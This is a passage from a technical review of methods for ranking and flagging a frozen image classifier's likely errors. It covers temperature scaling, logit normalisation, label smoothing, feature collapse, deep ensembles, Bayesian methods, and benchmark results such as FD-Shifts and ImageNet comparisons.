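When the probabilities are wrong, an engineer can transform the logits before computing the score. Temperature scaling divides them all by one positive number *T*:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature *T* above 1 lowers every MSP, and one below 1 raises it. Engineers usually choose the *T* that gives the correct labels of held-out examples the highest probability. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the confidence ranking, because a lower temperature reduces the influence of classes whose logits are far below the highest. With two classes the ranking stays the same, because the MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits. *Knowing When to Answer* claims that temperature scaling preserves the ranking and so cannot help to select outputs, but this is guaranteed only for two classes.

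Logit normalisation goes further and gives each input its own divisor. Cattelan and Silva subtract the mean logit *m*, divide by the *p*-norm of the result (a measure of its size) and use the largest value as the score:

$$g(x) = \max_k \frac{z_k - m}{\big(\sum_j |z_j - m|^p\big)^{1/p}}$$

Here *p* is a tunable number, unrelated to the probability in Chow's rule. The table applies both transformations to three invented photographs whose logits already have a mean of zero:

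| Photograph | Logits for hives, shingles, cellulitis | Label | MSP | MSP at *T* = 0.5 | Normalised score, *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, −6 | hives | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.53 |
| B | −0.8, 1.6, −0.8 | shingles | 0.846 | 0.984 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.4, 0.2, −0.6 | hives | 0.457 | 0.554 | 0.53 |

Normalisation subtracts one number from all of a photograph's logits and divides them by one positive number. This keeps the logits in the same order, so every label stays the same, but it changes how the photographs rank by confidence. The MSP ranks A above B, while the other two scores rank B above A. C's logits have the same pattern as A's at a tenth of the size, so normalisation gives both photographs the same score, even though C's MSP is below one half. Normalisation discards the size of the logits, which helps only if that size is misleading.

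It also fails for two classes, because the two logits are always equal and opposite after subtracting the mean, so every input gets the same score. For a network that separates malignant from benign lesions, the MSP, the temperature-scaled MSP and the logit gap all rank inputs identically. About the only adjustment left is a separate threshold for each label.

For networks with more classes, normalisation does not require the logits. The log softmax probabilities differ from the logits by a constant, and subtracting the mean removes it. A hospital that receives the probabilities of all classes, with enough decimal places, could compute the score itself.

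### Results on 84 ImageNet classifiers

Cattelan and Silva tested these scores on 84 published ImageNet classifiers, using ten random splits of 5,000 tuning and 45,000 test images. They chose *T* and *p* to minimise the AURC directly, and also tried the usual way of fitting *T*. The table gives the normalised AURC (lower is better) for two of the networks. The last column gives the average improvement over the MSP across all 84, counting gains below 0.01 as zero because an engineer could keep the MSP instead.

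| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 | Average gain, 84 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 | – |
| MSP, usual temperature | 0.351 | 0.185 | 0.037 |
| MSP, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 | 0.058 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.055 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.069 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalisation cut the normalised AURC by 62% and raised the failure AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87. Selective risk stayed above 5% with the MSP but reached 2% with the normalised score, while the system accepted 55.3% of the images. On VGG16, an older and less accurate network, no score improved on the MSP, and normalisation made the ranking worse.

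Tuned scores gave considerable gains for 58 of the 84 networks. For the other 26, the MSP was already as good as any score tested. This group includes recent, accurate networks, such as a vision transformer with an accuracy of 87.1%. After tuning, a network's AURC depended almost entirely on its accuracy. Networks that had seemed unable to detect their own errors already had the necessary information in their logits.

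The tuning needs few labels because *p* is a single parameter and whole numbers up to 10 were enough. On ImageNet, fewer than 500 labelled images brought the normalised score close to its best. Error predictors that learn thousands of weights need far more. The engineer can also use the same labelled images to check whether the tuned score beats the MSP, and keep the MSP if it doesn't.

The gains carried over to moderately altered images. A ResNet-50 was 80.8% accurate on ordinary test images and 58.9% accurate after the second of five levels of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur. To restore 80.8% accuracy among accepted outputs, the system could accept 52.3% of the corrupted images with the MSP, 55.9% with the tuned temperature and 58.6% with the normalised score, although Cattelan and Silva had tuned the last two only on uncorrupted images. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected test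 set, the three figures were 76.2%, 76.2% and 78.7%. These are the highest coverages each ranking allows at that accuracy, and finding the thresholds that achieve them requires labels for the altered images, which a deployed system rarely has.

### Training recipes that spoil the score

Cattelan and Silva found that the networks with poor scores were underconfident, although they had expected overconfidence. The MSPs were too low, probably because the networks spread too much probability over hundreds of implausible classes. Suppose an ImageNet network gives one class a logit of 8 and the other 999 classes a logit of 0. The MSP is 0.75, because the 999 small terms add up. If the network instead gives two classes logits of 8 and 7 and the rest very negative ones, the MSP is 0.73, almost the same, even though this image has a plausible rival label. At a temperature of 0.5, the two MSPs become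 0.9999 and 0.88. In EfficientNet-B3, the classes ranked 100th and lower together contributed about twice as much to the softmax sum as the runner-up did. Temperature scaling and normalisation reduced their contribution to less than 3% of the runner-up's.

One likely cause is label smoothing, a common training technique that takes a small amount, α, from the correct class's target of 1 and spreads it evenly over all *K* classes. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers and a road-scene network from scratch, varying only α. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy, but it consistently worsened the ranking of errors, and more smoothing did more damage. When they allowed only 1% of accepted ImageNet labels to be wrong, the smoothed networks could accept almost no images. On one street scene, networks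 trained with and without smoothing both labelled part of a pavement as road, but the smoothed network was extremely confident and the other was much less certain.

Their explanation comes from the gradient of the loss. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds a downward push on the leading logit. If the label is wrong with probability *e*, the average push is

$$\alpha\left(1 - \frac{1}{K} - e\right)$$

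With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the downward push on a label's logit is about 0.099 if the label is right 99% of the time, roughly twice the 0.050 for one that is right half the time. Normalisation counteracts this by lowering confidence where the leading logit is large, and Xia and colleagues found that it effectively restored the lost ranking.

Label smoothing is so common on ImageNet that some papers don't mention using it. An engineer who receives a finished network may therefore have to use held-out images to check whether the MSP ranks predictions well. A calibration test will not reveal a poor ranking. In Cattelan and Silva's experiments, the usual temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.131 to 0.030, the lowest of the methods they compared, but improved the ranking least among the tuned scores.

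### Probabilities that round to one

The rounding that weakened the MSP on CIFAR-10 happens because the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about 1 − 0.00000006. The MSP rounds to exactly 1 whether the leading logit is 18 or 28 above the only other logit, so it can't rank the two outputs.

Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on BREEDS, a set of ImageNet photographs sorted into broad classes. With 32-bit arithmetic, rounding affected 52.6% of the outputs of a vision transformer that was 97.9% accurate, and the MSP had a failure AUROC of 88.9%. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic, with the same weights and labels, raised the failure AUROC to 94.4% and lowered the AURC from 0.0046 to 0.0019. A less confident convolutional network had a failure AUROC of 92.2% at either precision. Storing the transformer's logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space lowered its failure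 AUROC to 72.7%.

They recommend 64-bit logits or a temperature above 1 before the softmax. Another remedy is to avoid the subtraction from 1 altogether. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class, the MSP equals

$$\frac{1}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_{j \ne \hat y} e^{z_j - z_{\hat y}}$$

Ranking outputs by −*S* therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the MSP, and 32-bit numbers can represent very small values of *S*. Rounding also weakens some published evidence for added estimators, because a method that beats a rounded MSP may not beat an exact one. In the skin-lesion study, the logits could probably separate many of the 84 photographs with a recorded probability of 1.00, but nobody knows whether the one misclassified photograph among them would rank below the rest.

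### Newer networks

Heng and Soh tested scores on three more recent networks. EVA is an ImageNet classifier with an accuracy of 84.3%. CLIP matches images to written descriptions and can use any list of class names. The third is DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained further to classify Amazon reviews. They also proposed a distance score. It measures how close an input's features lie to the training examples that the frozen network labelled correctly, and subtracts the closeness to those it labelled wrongly. The table gives normalised AURC on ordinary test data:

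| Score | EVA | CLIP | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP (a close equivalent for CLIP) | 0.256 | 0.542 | 0.368 |
| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.161 | 0.246 | 0.376 |
| Best combination with the distance score | 0.155 | 0.187 | 0.354 |

The MSP alone is not enough for EVA and CLIP. Most of the improvement over it comes from the logit gap, which needs no tuning, labels or access to features. Adding distances improved the result by only 0.006 on EVA but by 0.059 on CLIP, where the features seem to contain useful information that the gap misses. Heng and Soh did not include normalised logits in their comparison, and these beat the gap by 0.014 on average on the 84 ImageNet networks. A tuned logit score might therefore match the combination on EVA, but probably not on CLIP.

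The distance score also needs labelled training data. With 1% of the ImageNet training labels, a version of the combination scored 0.229 on CLIP. With 0.1%, about one image per class, it scored 0.245, the same as the gap alone.

The MSP is hard to beat even on networks trained to abstain. Some training methods add a separate output that decides when the network should withhold its answer. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers trained networks this way, discarded the extra output and got better selection from the MSP than from that output. Xia and colleagues report that scores designed for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection rank ordinary errors poorly.

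### Inputs that the logits cannot reveal as new

Chow's rule assumes that every input comes from the population that the probabilities describe. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule when some inputs come from elsewhere. Let *q* be the share of such novel inputs and *r(x)* how many times more common an input like *x* is among novel inputs than among familiar ones. If accepting a novel input costs 1 and flagging it costs nothing, the system should flag *x* whenever

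$$(1 - p) + \frac{q}{1-q}\, r(x) > c$$

Suppose that 1% of inputs are novel, *c* is 0.05, and the class probabilities give a label a 98% chance of being right. Chow's rule accepts the label, but the extended rule flags the input if *r(x)* is above about 3. Even exact class probabilities cannot supply *r(x)*, because they describe only how likely each class is for a familiar input.

The last layer discards much of the evidence that an input is new. The skin-lesion network turns 2,048 features into three logits, so the features can change in at least 2,045 independent directions without changing any logit. An eczema photograph could lie far from all training photographs along one of these directions and still have the same logits as a typical case of hives. A distance in feature space can detect that photograph, but no score computed from the logits can. This fits the results of Jaeger and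 colleagues, in which softmax scores did best or nearly best everywhere except on new classes.

Rescaling doesn't remove this limit. Temperature scaling only delays the rise of a ReLU network's maximum softmax probability towards 1 as an input grows in magnitude. The normalised score approaches a value that depends on the direction in which the input grows, and that value may be above or below the threshold.

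## The case for retraining with uncertainty built in

A distance in feature space can detect an eczema photograph that has ordinary logits only if the frozen network's features separate eczema from the three diseases it learned. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because the loss depends only on how well the network separates the training classes. Researchers who favour retraining therefore object that an added estimator relies on features learned without regard to uncertainty. They also object that it starts from one trained network, when the same data and procedure could have produced many others that give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. They propose either constraining the features during training or learning many plausible sets of weights.

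### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives an input unlike its training data the same features as a familiar input. No estimator that uses only the features can detect it. The overlap between cats and dogs in Li and colleagues' network is a milder form of the same problem.

Suppose a network receives two measurements of each rash. The first is about 0 for hives and 4 for shingles, and the second is 0 in every training case. The network can classify perfectly with the first measurement as its only feature. A new disease with measurements (0, 10) then gets a feature of 0, the same as a typical case of hives. If the network had kept both measurements, its accuracy on the training data would be the same, but the new case would lie 10 away from the hives mean.

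*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network trained to separate two clouds of points in a plane. The network squashed the plane onto a line, and a point far from both clouds landed among the features of one class. A second network, with a constraint on its features, kept the points' relative positions.

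They also trained image networks jointly with a Gaussian process that computes uncertainty from the features. A VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.498, no better than chance. A constrained Wide ResNet reached 0.959, though the constraint may explain only part of the gap because the architectures also differ. A second kind of Gaussian process reached 0.876 with an unconstrained VGG-19, which suggests that collapse is a matter of degree.

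*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a related problem in classifiers trained with the usual loss. In neural collapse, the features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the class means spread out evenly in one dimension fewer than there are classes. If the three-class skin-lesion network had fully collapsed, its 2,048-dimensional features for the training photographs would all lie at the corners of a triangle. The paper reports a particularly severe loss of dimensions in networks trained with labels on images from a single domain, which is how many medical classifiers are trained.

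### Training features to preserve distances

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state the remedy as a two-sided bound. If *f* computes the features, then for any two inputs at a distance $d(x_1,x_2)$,

$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; \lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1,x_2)$$

The lower bound rules out collapse. In the example, the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 10) are 10 apart but have the same feature, which violates the bound for any positive $K_L$. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, which would hurt accuracy on new images.

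The usual tool is spectral normalisation, which *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes as dividing each layer's weights by their spectral norm throughout training. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, so this enforces only the upper bound. The weights (1, 0), which produced the single feature in the example, already have a spectral norm of 1, yet they discard the second measurement.

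The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input *u* to its result *r(u)*. If *r* lengthens no difference by more than a factor *c* below 1, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-c)\lVert u-u'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert (u+r(u))-(u'+r(u'))\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\lVert u-u'\rVert$$

With *c* = 0.9, two inputs that are 10 apart are guaranteed to stay at least 1 apart after one layer, but only 0.1 apart after two. The bound guarantees almost nothing for a deep network, so the case for the method depends on experiments. Batch normalisation can weaken the upper bound too. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalisation layers in trained ResNets increased the distance between inputs by factors of up to about 12, so they normalised these layers as well.

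An engineer cannot apply spectral normalisation to a frozen network, because dividing the weights changes the outputs. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) lists a two-sided bound among the properties a safety-critical network should have, which would be a reason to plan for the bound before training.

The bound is only as useful as the distance used to compare inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that spectral normalisation corresponds to straight-line distance and that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. For photographs, straight-line distance compares pixels, so a picture of hives can be further from a dimmer picture of the same hives than from a picture of eczema on the same arm.

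### DUQ, SNGP and DDU

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), is one of three methods that use constrained features to estimate uncertainty in a single run. It replaces the softmax layer with a reference point, or centroid, for each class, and confidence falls with distance from the nearest centroid. DUQ constrains its features with a gradient penalty, an extra loss term that keeps them sensitive to changes in the input, rather than with spectral normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues object that DUQ confuses ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. If the centroids lie at 0 and 4, for example, an ambiguous photograph at 2 and an unfamiliar one at −2 are equally far from the nearest centroid. DUQ also failed to converge on CIFAR-100 in their experiments.

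*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which combines spectral normalisation of the hidden layers with an approximate Gaussian process as the last layer. The variance is meant to grow with distance from the training data, and it shrinks the logits much as the probit formula does in the Laplace approximation. But the approximation has a fixed number of weights, so its variance shrinks everywhere as training data accumulate. In a one-dimensional test by van Amersfoort and colleagues, SNGP was very uncertain in a region without data after training on 1,000 points, but almost certain there after training on a million points, all outside that region. Their method, DUE, avoids this by keeping a small set of representative points, and runs only 3% slower than a softmax network.

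Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. After training, one pass over the training data fits a Gaussian, with its own mean and covariance, to the features of each class. The density of a new input's features under these Gaussians measures epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty. The estimator is therefore post-hoc, and only the feature extractor needs special training.

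DDU also weakens the case for retraining some networks. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that residual connections alone make features more sensitive to the input, which may explain part of DDU's good results. Many frozen networks are ResNets, so they may already have some of this sensitivity.

### One trained network among many

Mukhoti and colleagues trained five softmax networks on the same simple data. All five had high entropy where the classes overlapped. In a gap without training data, a network's entropy could be anywhere from low to high.

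Suppose five networks distinguish hives from shingles. For an unfamiliar photograph, three give hives a probability of 0.95 and two give shingles 0.95. For an ambiguous one, all five give hives 0.59. The average probability of hives is 0.59 in both cases, but the networks' disagreement, computed the same way as for runs on altered inputs, is 0.48 for the unfamiliar photograph and zero for the ambiguous one. If the frozen network is one of the five, it gives its label for the unfamiliar photograph a probability of 0.95, and its softmax output does not show that the label depends on the random seed.

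Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much uncertainty comes from the random seed used in training and how much comes from the data. They randomly reweighted the training data many times, trained several networks with different seeds on each version, and split the disagreement between the networks into a part due to the data and a part due to the seeds. On two datasets of everyday images, one dataset of skin lesions and one of news articles, the data part was on average 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the seed part. An ensemble trained on the original data captured most of the seed part.

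They also used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects the weights, to approximate reweighted networks from a single trained network. The resulting uncertainty was about a tenth of what Monte Carlo dropout gave, and they suspect that a single network cannot reveal the effects of training randomness. Their theory assumes a correctly specified model and unlimited data, so the measurements support the argument better than the proofs do.

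### How retrained models represent many networks

Most retrained models approximate an average over the posterior distribution of the weights:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

The methods differ mainly in where the *S* sets of weights come from. Variational inference learns a mean and a variance for every weight by maximising

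$$\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\big)$$

where *q* is the learned distribution and *p(θ)* the prior. The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second penalises distance from the prior. Monte Carlo dropout uses the same network with different units switched off. Sampling methods, such as Langevin dynamics, add noise to the weight updates so that training keeps moving through plausible weights, and save many sets along the way. Deep ensembles train several networks from different random seeds.

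Evidential training has the network output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution directly instead of averaging over weights. This requires a different loss and a new interpretation of the output layer. The table gives the computing requirements that Gillis and Trappenberg list, as multiples of a single network's, for *S* sampled runs and *M* networks.

| Method | What training must change | Training cost | Inference cost |
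|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | Every weight gets a mean and a variance | 2 | *S* |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Dropout layers, if the network has none | 1 | *S* |
| Sampling methods | The weight updates, with many sets of weights saved | High | *S* |
| Deep ensemble | Nothing in the architecture, but *M* new sets of weights | *M* | *M* |
| Evidential training | The loss and the meaning of the outputs | 1 | 1 |
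| SNGP, DDU, DUQ | The hidden layers' training, and the last layer for SNGP and DUQ | Slightly above 1 | 1 |

Only the ensemble reliably reaches very different solutions, and Gillis and Trappenberg attribute its advantage to this. Variational inference and dropout stay close to one solution, while networks trained from different seeds lie in separate regions with high loss between them. Evidential training has a weaker record. In the *probly* tests by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), both evidential methods were worse than an ordinary network at selecting which ImageNet predictions to trust.

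### Fewer errors to detect

An added estimator can reduce accepted errors only by flagging inputs. A more accurate model gives the right label for some of them, so nobody has to handle them. Averaging several networks often improves accuracy because a mistake that one network makes by chance can be outvoted by the others. Mukhoti and colleagues measured the first three gains below, and Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, measured the last two:

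| Data | Network and ensemble size | Single accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, 5 | 95.98% | 96.59% | 15% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, 5 | 80.26% | 82.79% | 13% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, 3 | 74.8% | 76.01% | 5% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer, 3 | 80.67% | 82.19% | 8% |
| Road scenes (pixels) | UNet, 4 | 93.59% | 94.29% | 11% |

These are net reductions, so there may still be some negative flips. Methods that use fewer resources than a full ensemble don't reliably give the same benefit. On the road scenes, Monte Carlo dropout lowered pixel accuracy to 92.62%. Packed-Ensembles, which fit several small networks into one, used a quarter of the full ensemble's parameters and reached 93.65%, barely above the single network. On the vision transformer, they reached 79.23%, below the single network.

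### Whether the benefit is accuracy or uncertainty

In the results from Lafage and colleagues, the transformer ensemble lowered AUGRC from 3.89% to 3.46%. AUGRC depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC, and solving the formula for failure AUROC gives 0.870 for the single network and 0.872 for the ensemble. More than nine tenths of the improvement therefore comes from higher accuracy, and the ensemble is hardly better than the single network at ranking its own errors.

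Hofman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in active learning, where a model chooses which images people should label next. They started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added 1,000 per round. Ensembles clearly beat a single network that chose the images with the smallest gap between its two highest probabilities. But ensembles trained on randomly chosen images matched that network, so most of their advantage came from being better classifiers. Gillis and Trappenberg cite other work in which the ensembles' advantage shrank once researchers calibrated the individual networks.

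Mukhoti and colleagues ran active learning on handwritten digits with 60 ambiguous images for every clear one. When DDU's feature density chose the images, accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels, while a network that used softmax entropy peaked at 50%. Disagreement between ensemble members also worked well, and both methods beat the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, which is high for ambiguous images as well as unfamiliar ones. Separating ambiguity from unfamiliarity clearly helps when choosing which data to collect. It matters less for a monitor, which should flag both ambiguous and unfamiliar images if the predicted label is likely to be wrong.

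Higher accuracy is still a benefit, but it doesn't show that the retrained model gives better warnings, and a single network could also be made more accurate.

### The cost of new weights

A deep ensemble of five networks needs five training runs, five sets of stored weights and five forward passes per input. Single-pass methods such as DUE avoid most of this extra computation and storage, but they still replace the validated weights.

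All of these models therefore need new validation, and a proof about an ensemble would have to cover every member and the averaging step. Higher accuracy makes the repeated tests only slightly easier to pass. The network in the earlier example, with half the permitted error rate, has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tests without an error. An ensemble that made 15% fewer errors would have a 28% chance.

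### A new last layer on a frozen backbone

One compromise is to freeze the backbone, meaning every layer before the last, and train only a new last layer with uncertainty built in. A variational Bayesian last layer, for example, learns a distribution over that layer's weights and computes the average prediction in one forward pass. Another option is to train several last layers from different seeds and compare their predictions. Either way, the backbone runs only once per input, so the extra computation is small.

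Jain and Bates used a version of this design in their skin-lesion test. They computed 2,048 features per image with a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained ten small networks on those features, using only 900 images. The seeds again accounted for more of the disagreement than the data did, so training new heads (the layers on top of the backbone) can reveal some training randomness without changing the backbone.

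But all the heads receive the same features, so they can't undo feature collapse. Gillis and Trappenberg add that a shared backbone limits how different the heads can become. The new head is also a new classifier, so the design is post-hoc only if the system keeps reporting the original network's label.

### A retrained model used only as a monitor

The other compromise keeps the whole network frozen and adds a separate retrained model. The frozen network supplies every label, and the retrained model supplies only the confidence score. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites an argument for separating the two jobs, which is that the prediction task biases the uncertainty estimate when one method does both.

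As with the Laplace approximation, the score should be the probability of the reported label, not the retrained model's own MSP.

Suppose a frozen network misclassifies 402 of 10,000 images and an ensemble misclassifies 341, as in the CIFAR-10 accuracies above, and they give the same wrong label on 300 images. A monitor that flags every disagreement between them catches the frozen network's other 102 errors and raises 41 false alarms. The system then accepts 98.6% of the images with an error rate of 3.0%, compared with 4.0% for the frozen network alone and 3.4% for the ensemble alone. The 102 caught errors still need a fallback, whereas the ensemble alone would have labelled those images correctly.

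Disagreement between the monitor and the frozen network cannot reveal the 300 errors they share, though a low ensemble probability might still flag some of them. Training the monitor on different data or a different kind of input should reduce the number of shared errors. Running both takes about as much total compute as two networks if the monitor is an SNGP model, and six if it is an ensemble of five.

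Published results give little idea of how well one model can detect another network's errors. Hofman and colleagues and Lafage and colleagues test how well each model ranks its own errors, and a model could do that well but still be poor at detecting the errors of another network.

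## Do retrained Bayesian models detect more failures than added estimators?

Deep ensembles detect slightly more failures than a single network, and much of the gain comes from making fewer errors. The evidence for other retrained Bayesian models is weaker, and some rank inputs worse than an ordinary network. Most added estimators also perform about as well as the network's own output scores. But the large comparisons score each method on its own errors, so they offer only indirect evidence about which method would catch the errors of one validated network.

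Monte Carlo dropout can count as either an added estimator or a retrained model. Lafage and colleagues list it among the post-hoc methods because software can switch dropout on in a finished network. But in much of the published work, researchers train the network with dropout, which makes the method a kind of retrained model that takes little compute.

### Unfamiliar images

Daxberger and colleagues compared their last-layer Laplace approximation with four more computationally demanding Bayesian methods. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST's handwritten digits, then tested how well each method's confidence distinguished the dataset's own test images from those of other datasets. All figures are percentages, and the confidence column shows average confidence on images from the other datasets.

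| Method | Confidence, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.1 | 92.1 | 96.5 |
| Last-layer Laplace, default | 69.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace, variant selected for robustness | 55.7 | 92.4 | 96.4 |
| SWAG | 68.1 | 91.3 | 96.5 |
| Deep ensemble | 65.4 | 94.0 | 97.5 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a sampling method) | 69.4 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Variational inference | 58.8 | 88.7 | 95.8 |

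Only the ensemble clearly beat the plain network, closing about a quarter of the gap to a perfect detector on CIFAR-10. Laplace hardly changed the ranking. Variational inference lowered confidence on unfamiliar images by 17 points, but it separated them from ordinary images worse than the plain network did.

Laplace looks better on calibration. On rotated digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, all the Bayesian methods were much better calibrated than the plain network, and Laplace was competitive with the ensemble. The ensemble, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo need two to five times as much computation as a plain network, and Laplace avoids this overhead. An engineer who needs calibrated probabilities would probably choose Laplace. None of these tests measured how well the methods detect wrong labels.

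### Real errors under several kinds of shift

Jaeger and colleagues built the FD-Shifts benchmark to fill this gap. They trained small convolutional networks and a vision transformer on six image collections and computed the AURC of each score on familiar data and under several shifts. Two of the collections are closer to real use than CIFAR-10. CAMELYON contains tissue slides that may show tumours, and its shift is to slides from other hospitals. iWildCam contains photographs of animals from automatic cameras, and its shifts are to new cameras and to new species. The table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000, so 10 means an average selective risk of 1%. Lower values are better. Dropout scores come from 50 runs per image.

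| Test data | Convolutional: MSP | Convolutional: dropout | Convolutional: ConfidNet | Transformer: MSP | Transformer: dropout | Transformer: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, familiar hospitals | 10.1 | 6.93 | 5.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| Tissue, new hospital | 143 | 151 | 132 | 62.5 | 304 | 95.1 |
| Wildlife, familiar cameras | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 | 86.1 | 113 | 188 |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 | 70.6 | 145 | 170 |
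| Wildlife, new species | 217 | 180 | 214 | 267 | 163 | 360 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 9.77 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as new classes | 312 | 311 | 321 | 238 | 240 | 219 |

ConfidNet halved the MSP's AURC on familiar tissue slides and was also the best of the three convolutional scores at a new hospital. Because CAMELYON has only two classes, temperature scaling and logit normalisation can't improve the ranking, and a method that uses the features can help more. But these results varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues ran ten instead of the usual five. On wildlife photographs from familiar cameras, ConfidNet's AURC was more than twice the MSP's.

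A method that does well on familiar data can also do poorly under shift. Deep Gamblers trains the classifier with an extra output for abstaining. Used as a score, that output gave the best AURC of any convolutional method on familiar tissue slides, at 4.08. At a new hospital its AURC was 218, worse than the MSP's 143. The benchmark's averages would hide this, as would a validation set drawn only from the hospitals that supplied the training data.

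Mahalanobis scores beat the transformer's MSP only on some of the tests with new classes. They did better when the new classes were CIFAR-10 images for CIFAR-100, and when they were digits held out of the house-number training set (124 against 147). They did much worse with new animal species, and worse on every familiar or covariate-shifted test in the table.

Dropout is the only Bayesian method in the benchmark, which includes neither deep ensembles nor Laplace. It slightly improved the convolutional networks on most tests. On the transformer, it raised the AURC at a new hospital from 62.5 to 304 and roughly doubled it on new cameras and corrupted images. The AURC alone doesn't show whether the averaged labels became less accurate or the ranking became worse. Either way, an engineer who switched from the MSP to dropout because it did slightly better on familiar slides would have made the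 system far less safe at the new hospital.

The choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of score. The transformer's MSP had less than half the AURC (lower is better) of the convolutional network's best score at a new hospital, and about an eighth on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the transformer's lead to accuracy, because it was no better at ranking its own errors. These results support replacing a weak network with a stronger one, which doesn't need to be Bayesian.

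### Eighteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran the widest comparison of retrained and added methods. They reimplemented nineteen methods and tested eighteen on ImageNet, leaving out DUQ because of memory and stability problems. The eighteen include deep ensembles, dropout, SWAG, SNGP, DDU, last-layer Laplace, the Mahalanobis score, temperature scaling, added heads that predict the loss or the correctness of a label, and two forms of evidential training. The researchers trained each method for 50 passes over ImageNet, starting from a pretrained ResNet-50. They tuned each method's settings on validation data and repeated the best version with five random seeds. The plain network was 78.5% accurate.

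Most methods had a failure AUROC within 0.014 of the plain network's. Heteroscedastic classifiers, a recent family that predicts the logit noise for each input, did no better than the older methods, ensembles and dropout. Laplace and temperature scaling ranked errors only as well as the plain network but had a much lower calibration error, which matches what Daxberger and colleagues found on smaller images.

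If the plain network's failure AUROC is about 0.87, raising it by 0.014 lowers AUGRC as much as an extra 0.8 points of accuracy would. An ensemble of three ResNet-50s gained 1.2 points of accuracy in Mukhoti and colleagues' tests, so an ensemble can lower AUGRC more through higher accuracy than almost any method in this benchmark did through better ranking.

The two evidential methods were the exception, predicting which labels were wrong considerably better than the plain network did. But they were also less accurate, and their advantage disappeared at similar accuracies. As in the ten-image example, a less accurate classifier can have a higher failure AUROC if its extra errors are easy to detect.

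Mucsányi and colleagues checked this with the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which takes accuracy into account and equals one minus the AURC. Every method except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91, most scores fell within a range of 0.03, and only a few methods beat the plain network. The distributional methods benefited little from an advantage in these tests, where the benchmark reported the best of fourteen ways to turn each method's distribution into a single score.

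Many of those scores try to isolate epistemic uncertainty, for instance by measuring how much the sampled predictions disagree. But on ImageNet, the epistemic and aleatoric scores from the standard decomposition had rank correlations of at least 0.78 for all twelve distributional methods. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer training images of the kinds that people find ambiguous, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. A shallow ensemble, which shares one backbone among several output layers, was the best distributional method at detecting corrupted images, but it did only as well as the plain network when its epistemic score was used instead of its best one.

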